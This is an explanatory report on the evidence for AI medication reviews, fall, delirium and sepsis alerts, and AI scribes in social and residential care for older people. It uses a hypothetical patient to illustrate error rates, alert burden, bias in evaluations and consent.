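The clinician judged each record with the model's output on the screen, which could have influenced the verdict. This is known as anchoring. To estimate its effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. It flagged the same patients again in 96.4% of repeat runs, but it left unflagged patients unflagged in only 62.9%. If the reviewer had judged the records independently, the first run should have agreed with those judgements about as often as any later run. The expected agreement on whether each patient had a problem is

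(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

The reviewer actually agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases, which is 7.9 points higher. Normand and colleagues treat this gap as the minimum effect of anchoring. The calculation is rough and covers only whether a patient had a problem, so it can't measure how often the reviewer accepted a doubtful issue or overlooked a missing one.

The perfect sensitivity is particularly suspect. The reviewer found no problem in any of the 59 patients the model left unflagged, yet when the model was rerun on unflagged patients, it flagged them more than a third of the time. Those later flags may have been false alarms, or the blank result may have reassured the reviewer, which is a form of automation bias.

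The reviewer may also have accepted the model's flags too readily. The model flagged 46% of a wider sample of patients who had triggered no safety rule, and the reviewer agreed with 46 of the 51 flags they checked in this group. If those verdicts are right, about four adults in ten need a change to their medicines, which seems high. A practice with 10,000 adults would have to review about 4,600 flagged patients.

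Repeat runs also produced different advice for the same patient. On an automated score from 0 to 1, the average difference between a patient's best and worst runs was 0.55. If Mrs Pryce's GP and her pharmacist each submitted her record, they could receive quite different recommendations.

### What the records left out

The model and the reviewer both worked from coded records, without doctors' free-text notes or complete hospital records. A note might have recorded why the 80-year-old woman stopped her heart medicines. Without one, the reviewer's explanation was also an inference, though a reasonable one. In another case, the model advised starting insulin urgently for a woman with type 1 diabetes because her GP record had no insulin prescription. The reviewer reasoned that she must already have been receiving insulin from a hospital service whose prescriptions weren't in the GP record.

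A system with full notes might therefore do better, or it might repeat mistakes in them. If an AI scribe had wrongly recorded "spironolactone stopped" in Mrs Pryce's notes, a medication review could recommend restarting a medicine she was still taking.

### Newer models and missing trials

The secure computing environment couldn't run the largest models available in 2025. Of the four models that Normand and colleagues compared, gpt-oss-120b did best, with an average automated score of 0.46. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, scored 0.24. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason didn't improve its score.

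Models have become much more capable since then, and a current one would probably make fewer factual mistakes. Software could also look up a medicine's ingredients instead of relying on information stored in the model. Neither improvement would supply a missing reason for stopping aspirin or show what an 80-year-old wants from her treatment. A better model might detect that this information is missing and prompt for it, but the system in this study had no way to request information.

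*Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) benchmarks language models against clinical pharmacists in prescription review, and *Coupled Graph--Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) concerns a system for patients with several conditions. Better benchmark scores wouldn't show that patients come to less harm. Normand and colleagues cite a 2025 review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. Aro and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still call for prospective evidence that AI benefits patients. For now, they see its most plausible role as helping pharmacists decide whom to review first.

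An organisation considering such a tool can run a stricter test than the one in Cheshire and Merseyside. Pharmacists would review a sample of older patients on ten or more medicines, using the full notes and an interview, and write down their conclusions before seeing the software's. Two pharmacists should assess some of the same patients, as in an audit of notes. The team should run the software several times on each record and count missed problems, false alarms and unsafe interventions separately.

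## Using alerts for falls, delirium and deterioration

Somebody has to request a medication review, but risk-scoring software runs continuously and sends staff warnings unprompted. Suppose Mrs Pryce's breathlessness gets worse and she goes back into hospital. Overnight, the ward's software calculates from her electronic record that she has a 30% chance of falling during her stay. The hospital has set the threshold for warnings at 25%, so one appears on the nurse's screen.

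The warning can help Mrs Pryce only if staff act on it. The nurse has to notice it, go to the bedside, and measure Mrs Pryce's blood pressure lying down and then standing up. If it drops, a doctor has to decide whether to change the water tablet. If the nurse only ticks a box marked "high risk of falls", Mrs Pryce is as likely to fall as she was before.

A risk score also can't show which patients would benefit from extra attention. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis of 1.5 million hospital stays in their review of nursing-related research, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The patients most likely to be readmitted were not the ones who gained most from a follow-up programme. According to the analysis, choosing patients by expected benefit would have prevented up to 4,458 readmissions a year, compared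 with about 1,246 under the programme's actual rules. Some people at very high risk may already be getting all the care that would help them.

### How many alerts are right

Take 1,000 care-home residents, 50 of whom will fall in the period the tool covers. The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, which means it flags 80% of the people who will fall, or 40 residents. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly leaves alone 90% of the 950 who won't fall and wrongly flags the other 95. Staff receive 135 alerts, of which 40 are right. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40/135, or 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of people who will have the outcome,

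positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table shows how moving the threshold changes the number of missed falls and the workload. The figures are invented but plausible. They cover the same 1,000 residents and assume that a nurse spends 20 minutes on each alert.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Falls missed | Alerts | Alerts that are right | Nurse hours |
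|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 98% | 25 | 44 | 57% | 15 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 10 | 135 | 30% | 45 |
| Low | 90% | 76% | 5 | 273 | 16% | 91 |

If the nurse's visits prevent a quarter of the falls the tool predicts, using the middle threshold prevents ten falls for 45 hours of work. Using the low threshold prevents only one or two more and takes another 46 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nurse would otherwise have been doing, so managers should decide rather than the software's supplier.

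A larger share of alerts are false when the outcome is rarer. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 1,008 hospital admissions, half of them with delirium. Its positive predictive value was 84% on that group but 14% on a test group with a realistic mix of patients. The model was somewhat less accurate on new patients, but that explains little of the drop. Even with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, reducing the share of patients with delirium from half to 5% would cut the positive predictive value to about 20%.

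The accuracy of alerts from published fall models also needs adjusting for how common falls are on the ward. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* tested a model on 978 hospital patients, selected so that one in six had fallen. Sensitivity was 46% and specificity 86%, so about 40% of its alerts were right. On a ward where 5% of patients fall, only about 15% of alerts would be right, and the model would still miss more than half of the patients who fall.

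These calculations count one alert per person, but software that recalculates a score every hour can raise the same alarm repeatedly. After many alerts that needed no action, staff tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. This makes false alarms dangerous, because a nurse who has learned to dismiss them may also dismiss a correct one.

### Falls

The best recent trial of fall alarms tested the effect of using fewer of them. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, studied 18 wards in Melbourne that used pressure pads on beds and chairs to warn nurses when a patient got up. The pads are simple sensors rather than AI. In a stepped-wedge design, the wards switched at randomly chosen times to using few alarms or none. The patients who answered the trial's questionnaires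 had an average age of 70.

Neither reducing nor eliminating alarms produced a significant difference in falls. Hospital representatives had agreed before the trial that alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days. The largest plausible increase in falls was just under that limit with fewer alarms but 3.68 per 1,000 bed days with none, so the trial couldn't rule out a meaningful increase from eliminating alarms. The test of eliminating them was also incomplete, because the wards that gave up alarms had none in use in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. Patients on those wards reported less disturbed sleep.

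Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who weren't already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. AI could reduce the false alarms, but nurses would still need time to reach the patient, and a frail patient who is already standing can fall in much less than a minute. A risk score has the advantage of giving staff hours or days to act.

Kosmidis and colleagues describe a South Korean study of software that calculated each patient's fall risk every day and suggested preventive care. The study compared hospital units that had the tool with matched units that didn't, across 42,476 admissions. When the tool was introduced, nurses did more targeted prevention and the fall rate dropped, but the improvement did not continue to grow and injuries from falls did not decrease. Since the units weren't randomised, other differences between them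 could have contributed to the results.

Evidence for AI cameras is weaker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared matched patients from before and after another Korean hospital installed a system in 2022. Falls were less frequent afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* describes a planned Swedish study, which will also be observational.

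Some devices only detect a fall after it has happened. They can't prevent a broken hip, but they can shorten the time someone lies on the floor, which can itself cause lasting harm. Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein (2025) report in *Robots in Nursing Homes* that 78% of older people who fall need help to get up. Malinsky works for a company, Vigorous Mind, but the distinction between detecting and preventing falls is useful to any buyer. Suppliers of fall detectors should be able to show that their devices shorten time on the floor, but shouldn't be credited with reducing falls.

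### Delirium

Delirium is sudden confusion that often follows an infection, an operation or a new medicine, and staff often miss it.

Friedman and colleagues' model has run since February 2023 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Every day it scores patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care, using test results, vital signs and words from the clinical notes. Patients above the threshold appear in peach on the ward list and the rest in green. A specialist team uses the colours to decide whom to assess first. The team assesses patients with a standard bedside test and begins treatment if they have delirium. False alarms go to this small team, whose job is to assess people, and most lead to only one extra bedside test.

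In live use, the model had a reported sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 19%. The reported sensitivity is probably too high. The three figures imply about 540 cases among 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 the team found in the 3,031 admissions it assessed. The calculation therefore seems to have counted unassessed patients as free of delirium. The team was also less likely to assess patients marked green, so cases the model missed would tend to go undetected.

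Friedman and colleagues report that detection rose fourfold, from about 4% of assessments in 2018–19 to 17% in 2023–24. In the earlier period the team tried to assess every eligible patient once, and in the later one it concentrated on those the model had flagged. Testing higher-risk patients would be expected to raise the rate even if the total number of cases found stayed the same, but the team also found more cases, 519 compared with 184, with fewer assessments. That increase could partly reflect sicker patients, since the typical stay was twice as long in the later group.

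It is much less clear that patients did better. The typical daily dose of benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause delirium, fell by about 40% among patients who received them, but the share of patients receiving them rose from 21% to 45%. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the later patients had more pain, anxiety and agitation, but say they can't test this. The study did not measure whether delirium ended sooner.

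A delirium model may be less accurate at another hospital. *Enhancing Delirium Prediction and Prevention in Elderly Patients Through Machine Learning-Based Analysis* cites earlier research that compared pairs of patients, one with delirium and one without. A typical model gave the higher risk score to the patient with delirium about 85% of the time in its original setting and 75% elsewhere.

### Sepsis and deterioration on hospital wards

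Hospital alerts have mainly targeted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because delayed treatment can be fatal. Wong and colleagues' 2021 external validation of the sepsis model in Epic's record system is the best-known early study to raise concerns about such tools. NEJM Journal Watch cites it in describing earlier systems' results as mixed. Some hospitals have since combined the score with other evidence. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes a hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, that began using Epic's model for alerts in April 2023 and four months later added a laboratory test that sorts patients into unlikely, possible and probable sepsis.

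Since then, researchers have published two very large randomised trials of ward alerts. SCREEN, by Arabi and colleagues, covered 60,055 admissions at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The software used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, and raised an alert when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours. Wards switched at random times from silent alerts, which the computer logged but didn't display, to visible ones.

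According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible and 3.1% when they were silent. After adjustment for the ward and the time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23%). A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment because more of the visible alerts come late in the trial, and later patients in this one were more likely to have Covid-19. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on whether the adjustment correctly accounted for the pandemic.

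The alert burden seems to have been manageable. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that 14.6% of patients in the screening group triggered an alert. The median was three alerts per alerted patient, and nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of these patients. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of alerted patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of similar patients whose alerts were silent.

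More treatment may also have done harm. Cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis and gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follow antibiotics, were more common with visible alerts. These risks are serious for someone with weak kidneys and a failing heart, who can easily receive too much fluid. The patients' median age was 59, and the trial excluded people whose doctors had decided against full life support, who probably included many of the frailest.

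The other trial, of a warning system called CONCERN, had a more impressive result. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in 74 units of two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units without it. That is one death avoided for every 250 patients, a relative reduction of 42%, which is surprisingly large for a warning system.

The information CONCERN uses may explain the result. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the system tracks how often and when nurses assess each patient and converts the pattern into an hourly score. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are uneasy about, perhaps before the patient's blood pressure changes, and the score makes that unease visible to doctors. The announcement comes from the institution that led the work, and other hospitals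 still need to repeat the result. Changing how nurses chart, for instance by introducing an AI scribe, could also change what the score means.

Alerts, like AI scribes, can appear more effective in studies without a comparison group. In Kosmidis and colleagues' review, deaths on Canadian medical wards were 26% lower after staff began using an alert system called CHARTwatch. Compared with other wards over the same period, the reduction was 21%, with an interval from 50% fewer deaths to 24% more.

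Many evaluations of alerts do not measure patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* adds that the median wait for antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. This four-minute reduction may save few lives in an emergency department that already treated patients quickly.

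### Care homes and the operators' claims

Nursing-home companies report much larger benefits than any of these trials. Skilled Nursing News quotes executives from two of them, who spoke at a conference it organised. At Trilogy Health Services, about 300 high-risk residents wear a monitor on the chest. If a resident's temperature stays two degrees above its usual level for about an hour, a nurse receives an alert, examines the resident and calls a practitioner. Trilogy's chief nursing officer said the device had reduced hospitalisations by 60%. Her counterpart at Signature HealthCARE said falls decreased by 80% in the buildings where the company had installed AI fall prevention, starting with four.

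Neither speaker gave the number of events before and after, the length of the periods or a comparison group. At Signature, staff in Kentucky also each watch eight to ten residents by video and call the nurse when someone tries to get up. Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it measures the combined effect of the cameras, the software and an extra person watching, who may account for most of it.

Regression to the mean could produce such figures without any device. People chosen because something bad has just happened to them will usually do better next time, because the bad spell was partly bad luck. Suppose a company gives monitors to 20 residents who all went to hospital in the spring, and each has a 40% chance of going in any season. About eight will go in the summer, so hospitalisations will fall by about 60% even if the monitors have no effect. Trilogy hasn't said exactly how it chose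 its residents, but it did choose people at high risk of returning to hospital. Buildings chosen after a bad year for falls would improve in the same way.

Controlled studies in care homes suggest smaller effects. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a comparison of 94 US nursing homes that had an AI feature in their electronic records with 124 that had the same records without it. Falls with major injury decreased by 9% more in the homes with the AI feature (interval 1% to 17%). The homes weren't randomised. Many outcomes also came from assessments recorded by the homes' own staff, so software that changes record-keeping could change some of the results.

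In England, *The impact of digital technology in care homes on unplanned secondary care* found 25% fewer emergency admissions among residents registered with Health Call, a service that improves communication between care homes and the NHS. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the registered residents may have differed from the rest.

A programme to help care-home staff notice when a resident is becoming ill had promising pilot results that were not repeated in a randomised trial. In *The impact of a multi-component hospital avoidance programme in residential aged care*, White, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a combination of training, medical equipment and decision aids. The programme didn't use AI but, like AI alerts, it depended on staff responding. In a pilot at one home, hospital admissions had fallen by 19% and stays had become 31% shorter. The stepped-wedge trial covered 11 Australian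 homes, and the median age of residents sent to emergency departments was 86. Days in hospital rose by 27%, with an interval from 7% fewer to 74% more.

White and colleagues blame staff shortages and other pressures during the pandemic. Those conditions would also make an AI alert less effective, because a nurse looking after the whole building alone at 3 a.m. may not be able to respond. Trials like this are rare. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* found 26 studies, only one of which was randomised.

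### When a successful alert looks like a false one

When staff respond well to alerts, the tool's accuracy also becomes harder to judge. In the example of 1,000 residents, the tool flagged 40 people who were going to fall. If nurses prevent half of those falls, only 20 of the 135 alerts are followed by a fall, and the positive predictive value appears to drop from 30% to 15%. Sensitivity also appears to drop, from 80% to 67%, because only 20 of the 30 remaining falls were flagged. A manager who looked only at these figures might switch off a tool that was helping to prevent 20 falls.

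Retraining the model on these records could make its predictions worse. If nurses regularly prevent falls in patients who are dizzy on standing, the new data will show that such patients seldom fall, and the next version may stop flagging them. Alerts can also bias the data in the opposite direction, as probably happened at Mount Sinai, where an alert made staff more likely to look for delirium and so to find it.

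Silent alerts, as in SCREEN, avoid much of this problem. A care-home company could run the software in all its homes but display the alerts in only half, chosen at random, and compare falls, injuries and hospital admissions between the two groups. The comparison should include all residents, even those never flagged, because a nurse who spends 45 hours answering alerts has less time for other residents.

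## Recording care in homes, care homes and social work

When Mrs Pryce goes home from hospital, most of the people who write notes about her will not be doctors. One home-care worker helps her wash in the morning, and another comes in the evening. A council social worker visits to assess how much help she needs. Any of them might use an AI scribe, but researchers have tested scribes mainly in clinics, where a doctor talks to a patient for a few minutes and writes a single note.

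### How care records differ from clinic notes

Even a low error rate per note can leave most residents with an error in their records, because care notes build up over weeks and shifts. A care home that writes one note per resident per shift, with three shifts a day, produces about 90 notes a month for each resident. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the notes staff sign contain a false statement. If the errors fall at random, the chance that a resident's record contains at least one after a month is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%.

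Several notes read together may also reveal something that one note doesn't. A care worker's remark on Monday that Mrs Pryce's ankles are "a bit puffy" means little by itself. If three more workers notice the same thing by Friday, and she has gained two kilograms, her heart failure may be getting worse. Staff reading the notes can't see this pattern if the scribe leaves the remark out each time as small talk.

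Care workers also see things that nobody mentions. Mrs Pryce tells the social worker that she's fine and cooks for herself, but the social worker sees a scorched pan, a pile of unopened post, and Mrs Pryce holding on to the furniture as she crosses the room. An AI scribe working only from audio could write "independent with meals and mobility". To prevent this, the social worker has to describe what she sees aloud, which is awkward in front of Mrs Pryce, or add it to the note afterwards.

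That note can determine what support Mrs Pryce gets. Under the eligibility rules for council-funded care in England, a person counts as unable to do something if doing it causes them significant pain or distress, endangers them, or takes them much longer than it should. "Washes herself" and "washes herself, but it takes an hour and leaves her breathless" could therefore lead to different decisions.

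### What social workers told researchers

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. In Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the figure of 39 covers only the social workers, and the managers are additional.

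Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), so they have good reason to want help with paperwork. Parker, an associate director at the Institute, adds that 85 councils were using the same transcription tool in 2025.

Most of the social workers said that the tools saved time. Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar on children's social care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that some people had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years.

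Social workers have also found serious errors in AI-drafted notes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, though the client had "at no point" spoken of them. The social worker removed the statement before filing the note. Other interviewees described wrong names, "gibberish", and a passage about somebody's cat in a child's file. Some found the language too formal, and one said the way her tool referred to children was horrific.

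Some social workers checked a draft in two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Bruff said that nobody reported errors getting through in their own work, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. People can't report errors they didn't notice, so their confidence is poor evidence that their checking works.

Rowley, in *Scribe and Prejudice*, quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools. They could face professional or legal consequences for the software's mistakes. Parker adds that workers might find a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries harder to spot than a false statement. A council could test for such bias by running many transcripts through the tool twice, changing only the person's gender, and comparing the summaries.

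The rules also differ between organisations. Some councils ban the tools from statutory work (the assessments and meetings that the law requires), and some police forces ban them from joint meetings with social workers. A social worker may therefore have to take notes differently from one meeting to the next.

Councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency, partly because many had bought the tools to cope with a shortage of money and staff. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A second visit would double the notes to check and could take up the time needed to check them. Some councils carried out broader evaluations and involved people with experience of care, but others couldn't afford to.

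Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland tried an AI scribe in its adult protection team. At the CELCIS webinar, its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, said the pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. He described no comparison group, and he had deliberately chosen a team with many vacancies, so other teams might save less. The council has trained 1,100 staff, and about 300 of them use the scribe regularly. Morgan said he did not want to use the saved time to give social workers more cases.

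### What interviews can establish

One credible account of a false entry about suicide is enough to show that such errors happen, and it gives buyers a specific error to check for. Interviews can also uncover habits that nobody could understand from an activity log alone, such as some social workers' practice of dictating notes in the car after visits where the person didn't want to be recorded.

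The 39 interviews can't show how often the tools make errors or which product makes the fewest. All the social workers had used the tools, so the study can't represent those who refused to try them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, which sets out the project's plan, lists social workers, technology leads and managers as participants. People who receive care might have noticed different errors, such as a note that makes them sound more capable than they are.

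An audit could fill some of these gaps by comparing a random sample of signed care records with the recordings and counting the errors that remained after checking. Interviewees can't count these errors from memory.

### Dictation in German care homes

Nurses, like the clinicians in the Hawaii pilot, can overestimate the time they save. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' estimates with observers' timings in 14 German care homes. Observers followed 52 nurses through a full morning shift, and 44 of them again about eight weeks after the homes introduced an app called voize.

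With voize, the nurse dictates an entry into a smartphone, the software sorts the content into the right parts of the record, and the nurse approves it. Documentation time fell from about 54 minutes a shift to 39, an adjusted reduction of 15 minutes (95% interval 8 to 22). The nurses estimated that it fell by 31 minutes.

The study had no control group, and its observers worked for the company that makes voize. The company had hired them specifically for the study and did not link their pay to the results, and researchers from the Charité hospital in Berlin trained them. Even so, an observer who hoped the product worked could unintentionally record times that favoured it. Schwabe and colleagues also didn't record how many residents each nurse looked after on the observed shifts, so a lighter workload could explain some of the difference.

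Nobody audited the entries for accuracy. The nurses' average rating of the completeness of their documentation fell from 3.27 to 2.83 out of 5, and their rating of its quality fell from 3.38 to 3.03. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. If the declines are real, some of the 15 minutes saved may have come from writing less. That could be harmless if the nurses left out only repetition, but not if they left out clinical observations such as swollen ankles.

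Dictation at least lets the nurse include what she sees. She can say "left ankle swollen, shoe won't fasten" as she walks down the corridor. However, the entry contains only what she thought worth mentioning, and there is no recording of the resident's own words to check it against.

### Recording real care in Austria

Koeszegi (2026) describes a prototype for Austrian nursing homes that drafts notes from recordings of conversations between care workers and residents. Over 15 months, 24 care workers and 19 residents took part in its development. The team tried the system on four acted interactions and then on 40 recordings of real care.

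Every summary contained information useful for care documentation, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant that a care worker would have had to correct or delete. These faults were not necessarily clinically important, since even a line about the weather counts as irrelevant. The result therefore can't be compared with the clinic audits, which counted errors. If the 40 recordings were typical and independent, the rule of three suggests that at most about 7.5% of summaries would need no such editing.

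The model also drew incorrect inferences. As a hypothetical example, if a worker says "let's get you to the toilet before we have an accident", the summary could describe the resident as incontinent. A later assessment might repeat that description, and staff might start using pads that the resident doesn't need.

Some problems appeared only in real care and not in earlier stages of the design, including conflicts over privacy and autonomy. A care home that tests an AI scribe only on acted conversations will probably miss such problems, because an actor playing a resident has no real family secrets to mention while someone helps her dress.

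Care workers also talk about themselves, and the residential care system described in *From Generic to Personalized* put some of this information into residents' reports. If a worker mentions her own bad back, for example, the resident's report might list back pain as the resident's. Giving the model a profile of the worker reduced such content, but the reports then received lower evaluation scores. This method also requires the home to store personal information about its staff.

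Some privacy risks depend on where the software runs. *Prototype of a care documentation support system using audio recordings* (2024) describes an early system that ran speech recognition and the language model locally. A care home with such a system would not have to send recordings of a resident's morning wash to an outside company.

Notes written by people may be no better. In *Improving the quality of nursing documentation at a residential care home*, none of the audited patient records met the recommended standard. A care home, like a clinic, therefore needs a baseline audit of its notes before a pilot.

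### Home care

Home-care workers usually work alone, and the next worker may know only what the last one wrote. American home-care agencies already use AI for documentation, scheduling and training, according to a ConsumerAffairs summary of three reports from the National Council on Aging. The reports describe AI as a possible "workforce multiplier" for the country's 3.2 million paid home-care workers, but warn that its summaries can sound confident and be wrong. They recommend involving older people and care workers in choosing the tools.

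These are reasons to run a trial, but they don't show that a scribe improves home-care records. The small palliative care test in Halifax included home visits, but timed two trainee doctors. A home-care worker with 15 minutes to help someone wash, dress and eat has much less time to edit a draft.

### Voices the software may mishear

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. An auditor compares the transcript with what the person actually said and calculates

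word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. Mrs Pryce says, "I don't take the white one at night." If the software writes "do" for "don't", it has made one error in eight words, a rate of 12.5%. Writing "nights" for "night" gives the same rate, though only the first mistake changes what she takes. An audit of care conversations should count errors in negatives, medicines, names and numbers separately.

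At the CELCIS webinar, Bruff cited academic evidence that these tools can perform worse for people who have some accents or speech impediments, or whose first language isn't English. Social workers told the Institute that recordings made in hospitals, or of large families talking over each other, produced poor results.

The software can also add whole sentences. DailyAI's *AI transcription tools generate harmful hallucinations* (2024) describes a study in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented text in 1.4% of transcriptions. Of those, 38% included harmful content, which is about one in 190 of all transcriptions. Invented text was more common for people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke.

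Long pauses may be part of the reason. In an Associated Press investigation republished by Fortune (2024), software developers said that Whisper tended to invent text during pauses, background sounds or music. Someone with dementia may pause to search for a word while the television is on, which would combine these conditions. This is a reason to test for the problem, but it doesn't show how often errors occur when people with dementia are recorded. The figures also predate current products, which may make fewer of these errors.

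Recording tools need to recognise staff's speech as well as residents', particularly when staff dictate their notes. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a hospital system for nurses who mix Mandarin and English in the same sentence. Its developers trained a version of Whisper on mixed speech and adapted it to nursing vocabulary. A care home whose staff speak several first languages should ask the supplier whether it has tested the product on speakers like them.

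### Whom to include in a pilot

A pilot that records whoever agrees first will probably include too few people with unusual or impaired speech. The organisation should decide in advance how many recordings it needs from people over 80, people with dementia, people with impaired speech, speakers with strong regional accents, and care workers using a second language. One person can belong to several groups. The comparison group should be recorded in the same places, because otherwise the organisation could mistake errors caused by a noisy lounge for difficulty recognising older people's voices.

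Suppose 30% of notes in the comparison group contain an important error, and the organisation wants to know whether the rate for people with dementia is as high as 45%. It would need about 160 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few residents supply most of the notes. A small care home could pool its results with other homes, or use a smaller sample to look for serious errors without trying to estimate a rate.

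The auditors may also mishear someone whose speech is hard to follow. If the person agrees, a relative or regular care worker who knows their voice could help check unclear passages. The organisation should also count refusals, failed recordings and drafts that staff abandoned. Otherwise, a product that fails completely with the hardest voices would look better than one that transcribes them poorly.

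### Asking for consent when capacity changes

People are more willing to accept an AI note if they know that someone will check it. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed 1,127 carers in England and randomly showed each carer one of three versions of a social care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check.

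The unchecked version scored much worse on nearly every measure. The checked version scored higher than handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as an individual. The carers most opposed to AI tended to be older. The carers surveyed were judging a story rather than their own assessment, so the survey can't predict how many people would refuse in practice.

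Social workers told the Institute that most people readily agreed to be recorded. But the social workers found conversations about consent unhelpful in a crisis, and were unsure what counted as meaningful consent from someone with cognitive difficulties. Some would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia because recording could distress them.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Scotland has its own law. Under the Act, staff must presume that a person can decide, and must give them practical help to do so before concluding that they can't. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of their mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate their choice.

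The social worker could visit Mrs Pryce at the time of day when she is usually clearest, turn off the television and put the phone where she can see it. The social worker could explain that the phone will record them, that a computer will draft the notes, and that Mrs Pryce can refuse and still get the same help. She could ask Mrs Pryce to explain this in her own words, since Mrs Pryce might nod only to be polite. If Mrs Pryce understands and agrees, her consent counts even if she has forgotten the conversation by teatime. The social worker should ask again at the next visit.

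Someone who depends on a care worker to get to the toilet may find it hard to refuse that worker anything. A manager could ask whether the person agrees to be recorded before the worker arrives, and note a standing refusal so that nobody keeps asking.

If Mrs Pryce can't decide, her daughter can consent for her only if she has legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise, staff have to decide in Mrs Pryce's best interests. They should take into account what she has said in the past, consult those close to her where practicable, and consider whether the decision can wait until she is likely to be clearer. Staff can nearly always take notes by hand, so recording has to benefit her in some way and not just be convenient for the worker. If she becomes frightened or asks who is listening, the worker should stop recording, even if she agreed an hour earlier.

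In an emergency, the worker can leave the recorder off and write or dictate a note afterwards. But someone who refuses a recording may also object to AI processing a dictated account of the visit, so staff should ask about both when they can. Other people present, including a resident who shares the room, also need to know about the recording.

Staff shouldn't offer people a choice about being recorded unless the organisation will honour it. In Dumfries and Galloway, social workers visiting people at home let them refuse or stop the recording at any point, but for meetings in council offices, the council tells people it is recording and relies on its public duties as the legal basis.

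### Correcting the record

A note is easiest to correct before the worker leaves. If the social worker reads out the main points of her draft and they include "independent with meals", Mrs Pryce's daughter can mention the scorched pan. A copy of the final note, with a name and telephone number to call, gives the family another chance to correct it once they have had time to think.

Under UK data protection law, people can ask an organisation to correct personal information about them that is inaccurate or incomplete, which covers omissions as well as fabrications. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it has passed the information on, it must usually tell the recipients about the correction. The daughter can make the request with her mother's permission or suitable legal authority.

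Some disputes are about judgement. If the social worker still believes that Mrs Pryce can cook safely, the record should include both opinions and name who holds each. When the organisation corrects a factual error, it should keep a dated record of the original, because somebody may already have relied on it. It also has to reconsider any decision based on the error, since correcting "independent with meals" in the file won't by itself get Mrs Pryce help with meals.

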